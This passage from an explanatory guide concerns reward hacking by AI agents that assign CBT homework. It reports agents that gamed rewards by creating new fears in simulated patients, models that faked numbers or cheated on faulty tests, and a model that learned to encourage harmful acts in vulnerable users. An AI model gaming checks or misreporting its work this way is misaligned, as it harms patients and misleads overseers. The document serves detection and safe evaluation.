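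| What the reward measured | Treatments made up entirely of correct exposures |
|---|---|
| Fear of the feared cue | 0% |
| Average fear of both cues | 0% |
| Average fear of both cues, ignoring minus signs | 74% |
| Percentage fall in fear of the feared cue | 62%, or 100% after tuning the learning algorithm |
| Percentage fall in the difference between the two fears | 0% |
| Percentage fall in the combined size of the two fears | 100% |

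Tomasiak changed other settings as well as the reward, so the table is not a clean comparison of all six rewards. But the last two used the same patient model and tuned algorithm, so the difference between 0% and 100% comes from the reward.

The reward for reducing the difference was flawed because an agent could get a higher reward by making the patient worse than by treating them. Suppose a hypothetical patient's fear, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.8 for dogs and 0.2 for cats, a difference of 0.6. Good treatment lowers the fear of dogs to 0.3. This reduces the difference by 83%, to 0.1, so the reward is 83%. But if the agent leaves the fear of dogs at 0.8 and raises the fear of cats to 0.95, the difference becomes −0.15 and the reward is 125%.

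All 20 agents learned to do this, creating a new fear and leaving the old one untouched. The thesis is inconsistent about which action they chose, but only pairing the harmless cue with the unpleasant event fits the reported increase in fear. The last reward in the table prevents the trick by squaring both fears, adding them and taking the square root. With the same numbers, good treatment earns 56% and creating the new fear of cats earns −51%.

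The failed agents scored far above the correct treatment, which suggests a simple check. Before training, the team can calculate the reward that a clinician's treatment plan would earn on the simulated patients. If the agent later earns much more, someone should read its assignments before the team trusts the score.

### Shortcuts in current language models

Language models also take shortcuts when they can choose their own actions. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models computer tasks that they could solve either honestly or by taking a shortcut. They took shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of runs, depending on the model. In one run, a model read the program that would check its work, saw that it only looked for certain numbers in a report, and made up plausible ones. A homework log has the same weakness if it only checks whether a box is ticked.

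Two of the models shared an architecture and initial training. The one whose later training relied mainly on reinforcement learning took shortcuts in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for the other. Their later training also differed in other ways, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence that reinforcement learning caused the difference. All 13 models took more shortcuts on harder versions of the tasks. A team should therefore include simulated patients who are hard to help, because an agent that behaves well with easy patients may take shortcuts with harder ones.

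Better safeguards, including stricter checks and keeping grading files out of the models' reach, reduced the overall rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and barely changed how often the models succeeded. A clinic should likewise keep its task standards where the agent can't edit them.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and seven leading agents took them in 57.1% of runs. Prompting the agents to produce valid work reduced this rate by only 6.2 percentage points, so telling a CBT agent to keep its homework therapeutic may not be enough. However, neither benchmark can predict how often a CBT agent will assign homework that is too easy.

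Models can take shortcuts even without being trained on the reward. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Of 68 agents that worked alone and were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated. Of 68 agents that worked in teams and were not told this, 4 cheated. A CBT agent's prompt could contain a similar sentence, such as "homework counts once the patient marks it as done", so the team testing the agent should run the matched test with and without that sentence.

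Vaid also found that agents are more likely to cheat when they see that another agent has. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record cheated. If a clinic's agents can read each other's past assignments, the team should add a few trivial tasks marked "completed" to the record and check whether new homework gets easier. The result will depend on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

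Making homework too easy is harder to identify than cheating on a programming test. Vaid's agents broke an explicit rule, but a short exposure may be what a patient needs. A single easy assignment is weak evidence that the agent is making homework too easy, so the homework test compares many assignments given to matched patients.

The closest evidence to therapy comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which trained a small language model to get positive ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, some users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave better ratings to replies that encouraged it. The model learned to encourage them, even when only 2% of users rewarded such replies. It recognised those users from their background information and gave everyone else appropriate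 advice.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to prevent the harmful behaviour. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in therapy-like conversations, but in a booking task it led the model to replace an obvious lie with subtle discouragement.

A homework agent could similarly learn to give trivial tasks only to patients who like avoiding hard ones. If 2% of patients got level 1 instead of level 3, the average difficulty would fall by only 0.04 levels. A test with 50 randomly chosen patients would have a 36% chance of including none of these patients, and a test with 150 would have about a 5% chance. The team should include many patients who strongly tend to avoid hard tasks, and report their results separately.

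Williams and colleagues tested only simulated users, and their largest model was small by current standards. Those users also rewarded harmful advice directly, while a completion reward depends on what patients do. But giving in to a reluctant patient can raise both ratings and completion. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats excessive agreement as a form of reward hacking that training amplifies. *SycoEval-EM* (2026), which tests models in simulated emergency consultations, warns that training models to satisfy patients may teach them to give patients what they want even when it breaks clinical guidelines.

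### Where simulated patients fall short

ODRA's high score for realistic resistance means that its simulated patients follow their instructions, not that they resist as real patients do. The psychologists who ranked its sessions found its patients more realistic than those of the two other systems, but they did not compare the sessions with transcripts of real therapy.

Simulated patients also don't change as people do. ODRA's patients always drift back towards the same baseline. If a reply has no effect, about half of any earlier improvement disappears within roughly four turns. They can't become more confident after a successful exposure or learn over several weeks that refusing leads to easier homework. A team can add such changes to an eight-week test, but it will have to guess their size.

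An agent can also exploit the patient model. In ODRA, nine consecutive replies with the maximum helpful effect would make even the most resistant patient cooperative. An agent trained with these patients might learn to flatter them until they agreed to anything, which may not work on a real person.

Some of Tomasiak's agents taught the simulated patient to fear a harmless cue, then presented it together with the cue the patient already feared, which made both fears fall faster. This worked because the patient model adds up the fears caused by cues that appear together. A patient with a fear of 1 for each cue expects 2, so when nothing happens, the surprise is twice as large as it would be for one cue. With a learning rate of 0.1, each fear falls by 0.2 instead of 0.1. Therapists should not try this with real patients, even though it works in the model.

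One protection is to test the agent on a different kind of simulated patient from the one used in training, as Tomasiak suggests for future work. A trick that depends on one model's equations will often fail on another. The second model doesn't have to be more detailed. Nofshin and colleagues consider two models of a person equivalent if the agent's best decisions are the same for both, even when the simulated people behave differently. If the best homework differs between two plausible patient models, the team needs data from real patients to choose between the models.

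People should also read some of the conversations, especially the highest-scoring ones, because successful exploits are likely to be among them. *Doctor-R1* (2025) describes an AI doctor that learned from simulated patients. Its developers reviewed about 50 high-reward conversations a day and found that, early in training, the model repeated empathetic statements to raise its empathy score while giving little information.

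### Proposed criteria for release

The thresholds below are proposals, not established standards. A clinic should adjust them with its clinicians before seeing any results, and require the agent to meet all of them.

| Check | Proposed threshold for passing |
|---|---|
| Extra easing for reluctant patients caused by the reward | The whole 95% confidence interval is below 0.5 levels |
| Average level for willing patients | At most 0.25 levels lower than without the reward |
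| Average task length for reluctant patients | At least 80% of the length without the reward |
| Required elements | Present in at least 95% of tasks overall and 90% in each reluctance group |
| Tasks below the difficulty floor without approval | None |
| Patients who can't manage the task | In at least 90% of cases, the agent offers a useful simpler task with a planned return, or refers the patient |
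| Prepared partial attempts | The grader accepts at most 10 of 100 |
| Prepared full attempts | The grader rejects at most 5 of 100 |
| Second patient simulator | The agent meets the same thresholds |

The agent in the invented results would fail. It eased homework by one extra level (confidence interval about 0.6 to 1.4), and its tasks for reluctant patients were too short and often lacked required elements. It would pass the check on willing patients, whose homework became only 0.2 levels easier.

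If the confidence interval for extra easing includes 0.5, the team should add more profiles before deciding. The limit for partial attempts also allows for chance, because a grader that accepts 10 of 100 partial attempts could have a true acceptance rate as high as about 18%.

After a failure, the team should change the reward, the floor or the prompt and test again with new profiles. If the team kept adjusting the agent until it passed with the original 50 profiles, the test would become another score the agent could exploit. An agent that passes is ready for a small, closely supervised trial with patients. The team should repeat the test whenever it changes the underlying model or the prompt.

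## Measuring progress with assessments kept out of training

An agent that passes its tests with simulated patients can still fail with real ones, so the clinic has to keep checking whether its patients get better. To do this, it needs a held-out assessment, a measure of progress that nobody uses to train, tune or select the agent. Machine-learning developers similarly test a finished model on data they kept out of training, because a model can do well on examples it learned from and badly on new ones.

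### What makes an assessment held out

Suppose the clinic tests the patient who fears dogs every three months by measuring how close they will stand to an unfamiliar dog in a park. The test stays held out under four conditions:

1. The agent never sees the results. If they appear in the notes it reads, later training can pick them up as a signal.
2. The agent cannot teach to the test. Helping the patient approach dogs is its job, but it should not know which dog or park the clinic will use. Three months of practice with the test dog would improve the result more than the patient's life.
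3. The agent cannot influence the test. Someone else schedules it, asks the questions and records the answers. An agent that congratulated patients on their recovery the evening before a questionnaire could improve their scores without helping them.
4. Developers do not use the results to choose between versions of the agent.

A team can easily break the last condition without noticing. Suppose it tries ten equally good versions on 175 patients each. By luck alone, the highest-scoring version will come out about 0.12 standard deviations above the true average they share. The team should therefore test the version it chose again on new patients, just as it uses new profiles after a failed test with simulated patients.

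A clinic can still use a result from a held-out assessment to withdraw an agent that is failing patients. Occasional withdrawals give developers much less to optimise against than a ranking of ten versions would. The clinic should judge any replacement on new patients.

Clinicians must be able to see the results, even though the agent and its developers cannot. The PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, includes a question about thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and someone has to act on a worrying answer the same day. The agent also needs some information about symptoms so that it can stop making homework harder when a patient gets worse. A short weekly check-in can provide this, but the clinic should keep it separate from the held-out assessment.

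### Four kinds of assessment

| Assessment | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom questionnaire | The PHQ-9 for depression or the GAD-7 for anxiety | Cheap and easy to repeat | Patients may give the answers they think the clinic wants |
| Blinded interview | A clinician who does not know which agent the patient used asks about symptoms and daily life | Can follow up vague answers | Expensive, and still depends on the patient's account |
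| Behavioural test | The patient approaches an unfamiliar dog | Shows what the patient can do | Covers one situation, and many fears are hard to stage |
| Test of CBT skill | The patient completes a thought record about a new situation | Tests what the homework was meant to teach | A skilled patient may not feel or live any better |

Questionnaires can overstate progress when homework is too easy. A patient with a phobia of dogs who avoids them may feel calm for weeks and report little anxiety. The behavioural test would reveal the remaining fear, so it is the better main measure for a specific phobia. It suits depression less well, because a test can't recreate a patient's ordinary week.

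In a blinded interview, patients can reveal which agent they used by mentioning something it asked them to do. The clinic can ask interviewers at the end to guess which agent each patient used. If they guess right much more often than chance, the blinding has failed.

A skill test can show, before symptoms change, that homework is teaching something. But the teenager who dreads the maths test might learn to write excellent thought records and still stay home that day. A skill test is therefore useful as a second measure but poor as the main one.

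The clinic should name its main measure before it sees any results. If it tested four unrelated measures at the usual 5% significance level and counted a difference on any of them, it would have a 19% chance of finding a difference even if none existed.

### The AI-CBT trial for chronic pain

AI-CBT, a program for chronic back pain that predates today's language models, was tested in a trial with patients that used a separate outcome. *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Newman and colleagues, 2022) compared it with standard CBT by telephone in 278 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Both groups had ten weekly modules on coping with pain and a walking goal 10% above the previous week's average, the same formula as in COPES.

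Patients in standard CBT had a 45-minute call with a therapist each week. In the other group, a program chose between that call, a 15-minute call and a recorded session with personal feedback from the therapist. According to the trial's protocol (Piette, Krein and colleagues, 2016), the program used LinUCB, a bandit algorithm that predicts the reward of each option from information about the patient and adds a bonus to options whose rewards are still uncertain.

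Patients supplied the information in a short automated phone call every day. In the protocol, the program's reward was the patient's step count, which the patient read from a pedometer. Patients' reports of skill practice helped the program predict which session would work but did not count toward its reward. The reward changed before the trial ran. According to Healio's *For chronic pain, AI-assisted therapy may be just as good as standard* (2022), the program scored each patient's week on both step counts and how much pain interfered with their life.

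The primary outcome was the score on the Roland Morris Disability Questionnaire after three months. The score is the number of statements, out of 24 about the effects of back pain, that patients say apply to them, so a lower score is better. Under the protocol, research assistants collected the answers by telephone, separately from the daily calls.

The trial tested for noninferiority, meaning that AI-CBT did not have to be better than standard CBT but could not be worse by more than a set margin. The protocol set the margin at 2 points. At three months, patients in the AI-CBT group scored 0.72 points lower on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.06 lower to 0.62 higher. At six months they scored 1.24 points lower, with an interval from 2.48 lower to no difference. Healio also reports these results:

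| Result | AI-CBT | Standard CBT |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a meaningful improvement in disability at six months | 37% | 19% |
| Patients with a meaningful improvement in pain intensity at six months | 29% | 17% |
| Completion rate for weekly sessions | 82% | 57% |
| Therapist time, relative to standard CBT | 30% | 100% |

The program saved more therapist time than its designers expected. Their simulations predicted that it would use 44% of the usual time and achieve 93% of the usual gain in physical activity.

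### How far the reward and the outcome overlapped

The program never received the Roland Morris scores, so the primary outcome was held out of training. But the scores were not fully independent of the reward. Some of the questionnaire's statements are about walking, and the whole questionnaire is about what pain stops people from doing, which is close to the daily question about interference. A patient who learned to give more cheerful answers on the daily calls might have done the same on the questionnaire.

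The overlap was greater for two secondary outcomes. Pain interference was part of the reward, and the protocol took the daily question about it from the same questionnaire that measured the outcome. Patients reported their pain intensity every day, and the program used these reports to choose sessions. The improvement in disability is therefore stronger evidence than the improvement in pain. A blinded interview or a walking test would have provided even stronger evidence, because patients knew which treatment they were getting.

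The program also had few ways to raise its reward without helping patients. It chose only the type of session and could not change the walking goal, the skills patients practised or the questions on the daily call. The protocol discarded implausible jumps in step counts as missing data, and missing data kept patients on longer sessions with a therapist. An expert panel could add hard limits. One suggested rule would have given patients two full-length sessions if their activity fell by more than 20% two weeks in a row.

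According to the protocol, patients in an earlier trial completed recorded sessions more than 90% of the time. If the same program had rewarded its agent for completed sessions, the agent might have given recordings to almost everyone, including patients who needed a therapist.

The trial supports the treatment as a whole but cannot show that the program's choices mattered, because no group had the same mix of sessions assigned at random. Recorded feedback may be enough for many patients. MIMS reports in *Self-directed CBT a viable alternative to clinician-delivered CBT for chronic pain* that, in a later trial with 764 patients, self-directed CBT with weekly recorded feedback reduced pain interference modestly more than CBT with a clinician. Neither trial tested an agent that chooses homework.

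### What blinded ratings of a session leave out

Experts can also evaluate a CBT agent by rating its sessions without knowing who conducted them. Limbic, a British company, did this for a system that adds a "cognitive layer", software that guides a language model's clinical reasoning. The results appeared in Nature Medicine as *A cognitive layer architecture to support large-language model performance in psychotherapy interactions* (Rollwage, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026).

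In the randomised part, 227 people with symptoms of depression or anxiety each had one CBT session by text, as Intelligibberish reports in *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026). Each session was with a human therapist, an ordinary language model or a model that used Limbic's layer. Clinicians trained in CBT then rated the transcripts without knowing which of the three had provided the session.

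Models with the layer scored 43% higher on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale than models without it. According to Limbic's own summary of the study, 74.3% of the AI sessions scored higher than the top 10% of human sessions on "clinician wellbeing ratings". The advantage over models without the layer appeared with all four language models named in the summary.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the AI got easier patients, and blinding kept raters from favouring one side. The study is therefore good evidence that the layer improves experts' ratings of a single text session. The comparison with human therapists is less certain to hold in other settings, because therapists who usually talk to patients may do worse by text.

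The ratings provide little information about homework because, like ODRA, they cover only one session. To detect homework that gets easier from week to week, raters would need to see a whole course of assignments and what the patient could do at each point.

The study's second part used 19,674 transcripts of ordinary use by 8,920 users, according to the newsletter Therapist Brief, which also notes that the lead researchers work for Limbic. Limbic's press release on Business Wire reports that 51.7% of users with the highest exposure to the layer recovered, compared with 32.8% of those with lower exposure.

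Nobody assigned users to high or low exposure at random, so this gap has the same weakness as the correlation between homework and improvement. Suppose the layer had no effect, but motivated users recovered 60% of the time and others 25%. The same gap would still appear if motivated users made up 76% of the high-exposure group and 22% of the other. These shares are hypothetical, and the layer may well help. To find out how much, Limbic would have to assign users at random and measure their recovery.

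### When someone pays for the outcome

An organisation will optimise an outcome that its income depends on, even if no program trains on that outcome. On July 5, 2026, the US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) began ACCESS, a ten-year test of payments that depend on outcomes. It covers technology-supported care for people on Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled Americans. CMS had approved more than 150 organisations before the launch, according to LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers.

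CMS's *ACCESS Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets these terms for depression and anxiety until the end of 2027:

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Maximum payment per patient | $180 for the first year, $90 for a follow-on year |
| Payment during the year | Up to half; CMS withholds the rest until it has the results |
| Depression target | PHQ-9 score falls by at least 5 points if it began at 10 or more; otherwise it ends below 10 |
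| Anxiety target | GAD-7 score falls by at least 4 points if it began at 10 or more; otherwise it ends below 10 |
| Success rate needed for full payment | 50% of patients must meet both targets |
| Patients who quit or lose contact | They stay in the calculation |

If fewer than half of the patients succeed, the payment shrinks in proportion, but CMS's *ACCESS Model Request for Applications* limits the reduction to half. Medicare pays 80% of the maximum, or $144 for a first-year patient, and the rest is the patient's share. For 100 such patients, leaving aside a separate deduction for duplicate care, Medicare would pay:

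| Patients who meet both targets | Medicare payment |
|---|---|
| 10 | $7,200 |
| 25 | $7,200 |
| 40 | $11,520 |
| 50 | $14,400 |
| 80 | $14,400 |

Between 25 and 50 successes, each additional success earns an organisation $288. Outside that range, additional successes earn nothing, although CMS can remove organisations that perform poorly and plans to publish each one's results. The targets also create a threshold for each patient. If a patient's PHQ-9 score starts at 16, it must fall to 11 or lower to count as a success, and a further fall from 11 to 5 earns nothing more.

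This is still a much better incentive than paying for completed homework, because an organisation that assigns only trivial exercises gains nothing unless patients report fewer symptoms. Measuring change from each patient's own starting point also gives organisations less reason to avoid people with severe symptoms. Counting patients who quit removes an easy way to improve the success rate.

But the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 are no longer held out. The organisations collect the answers themselves, and a company that keeps whichever version of its agent produces the most successes is selecting by the measure that determines its pay. It could also give patients the questionnaires when they are likely to be feeling better. CMS accepts final scores for depression and anxiety up to 180 days before the end of the year, and a success still counts if the patient later gets worse.

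Suppose ordinary ups and downs give a patient a 30% chance of meeting both targets in any given month. If the organisation asked every month for six months and submitted the first successful result, the chance would rise to 88%. The real increase would be smaller, because the months are not independent.

CMS has some protection against this. Organisations may not change the wording of the questionnaires and must keep records for audits. They must also report scores every quarter, even after an early success. At the end of the year, patients answer one question about how much they have changed since treatment began, and payment depends only on submitting the answer. If PHQ-9 scores improved while most patients answered "no change", CMS would have reason to doubt the scores.

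The strongest check is an independent evaluation that randomly assigns eligible people to ACCESS or a comparison group, at first in a ratio of 90 to 10. It will use insurance claims, surveys and other data. It can show whether ACCESS as a whole helps patients, but a clinic will need its own comparison to find out whether its agent makes homework too easy. No results are available yet, because organisations cannot submit final scores for the first patients with depression or anxiety until January 2027.

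### A monitoring routine

After release, the clinic should plot homework completion, homework difficulty and progress measured by the held-out assessments on the same chart, grouping patients by when they started. In this invented example, progress is the average improvement after three months, in standard deviations.

| Patients who started in | Recorded completion | Average level | Left treatment | Progress of those who stayed | Progress of everyone |
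|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 58% | 3.1 | 20% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| April to June | 67% | 2.6 | 28% | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| July to September | 78% | 2.0 | 36% | 0.60 | 0.42 |

Completion rises by 20 percentage points while patients who stay make no more progress than before. This is the main warning sign that homework has become too easy, and the drop in difficulty supports that interpretation. The results in the last column are worse, because more patients are leaving and those who leave improve by only 0.10.

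The opposite pattern, in which completion falls while progress rises, may simply mean that the agent is assigning harder and more useful homework.

Dropout can also raise the completion rate directly. Suppose 60 patients complete 80% of their homework and the other 40 complete 30%, which gives an overall rate of 60%. If 30 of those 40 drop out, the rate rises to 73%, although nobody has done more homework.

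The clinic should therefore try to assess everyone who started. Under the AI-CBT protocol, research assistants telephoned patients for the main survey and patients were paid $20 for each interview, so taking part did not depend on using the program. Some people will still not answer. For the last group in the table, the clinic could calculate the average twice, assuming first that those who left did not improve (0.38) and then that they improved as much as those who stayed (0.60). If its conclusion depends on the assumption, it needs to reach more of those who left.

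Comparing one quarter with the next is weak evidence, because the patients, the season and the staff may all have changed. A better comparison randomly assigns new patients either to the current agent or to a fixed reference, such as the version first released or homework chosen by clinicians. The number of patients needed in each group is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference to detect, in standard deviations. The number 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

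| Difference to detect | Patients per group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 63 |
| 0.3 standard deviations | 175 |
| 0.2 standard deviations | 393 |

A difference of 0.3 standard deviations is a reasonable target for many clinics, and equals 1.5 points if PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the clinic expects to lose contact with 20% of patients, it should start with 219 per group. Equal groups require the fewest patients. With a 90:10 split like the one in ACCESS, the clinic would need about 970 patients in total instead of 350, before allowing for lost contact.

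Group size also determines whether the clinic can call progress flat. If two groups of 175 improve equally, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.21 to 0.21, so a benefit of 0.3 is unlikely. With 50 per group, the interval runs from about −0.39 to 0.39, so the clinic could easily have missed a useful benefit.

Small declines take even longer to confirm. To detect the fall from 0.50 to 0.42 in the example, the clinic would need about 2,450 patients in each quarter. It can detect the drop in assigned difficulty much sooner, so it should investigate when completion rises and difficulty falls, without waiting for proof that patients are doing worse.

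### Explaining a warning and acting on it

Rising completion with flat progress does not prove that the agent has made homework too easy. The AI support tool described earlier, also made by Limbic, increased engagement but not improvement. *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tool was 2.4 times as engaging as digital workbooks and kept people engaged 3.8 times as long. These figures measure engagement rather than completed homework, and they don't indicate that the exercises were easier. The table lists several explanations a clinic should check.

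| Possible explanation | Evidence for it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent assigns easier homework | Clinicians who do not know the dates rate recent tasks as easier or find required elements missing | Return to the earlier version, then correct the reward, floor or prompt |
| The grader has become more lenient | Clinicians accept fewer of the same submissions | Correct the completion rate and fix the grader |
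| Patients who struggled have left | Completion has not risen among those who stayed | Contact those who left and find out why |
| New patients have milder symptoms | Their first scores leave little room for improvement | Compare patients with similar first scores |
| The measure misses the improvement | Patients do better on a behavioural test but not on the questionnaire | Add a more suitable measure for the next group and keep the old one |
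| Progress takes longer to appear | Earlier groups improved between three and six months | Assess the same patients again before changing the agent |
| Patients do more homework that does not help | Difficulty and content have not changed | Have clinicians review the exercises themselves |

More than one explanation can be true at once. An agent might assign easier homework to new patients with milder symptoms, and the clinic would have to decide whether those symptoms justified making it easier.

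The clinic should first stop updating the agent, so that the problem does not change while staff investigate it. Clinicians can then compare perhaps 100 assignments from before the rise in completion with 100 from after it, and regrade a sample of the submissions. This takes days, whereas another round of assessments takes months. In the meantime, a clinician should review every patient who completes most of their homework without improving, because these patients may need different treatment whatever the cause.

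Before release, the clinic should also set a deadline for explaining any warning. For example, it could give new patients the reference version if staff have not found a harmless explanation within four weeks. Without a deadline, a team that likes its completion figures can keep finding reasons to wait.
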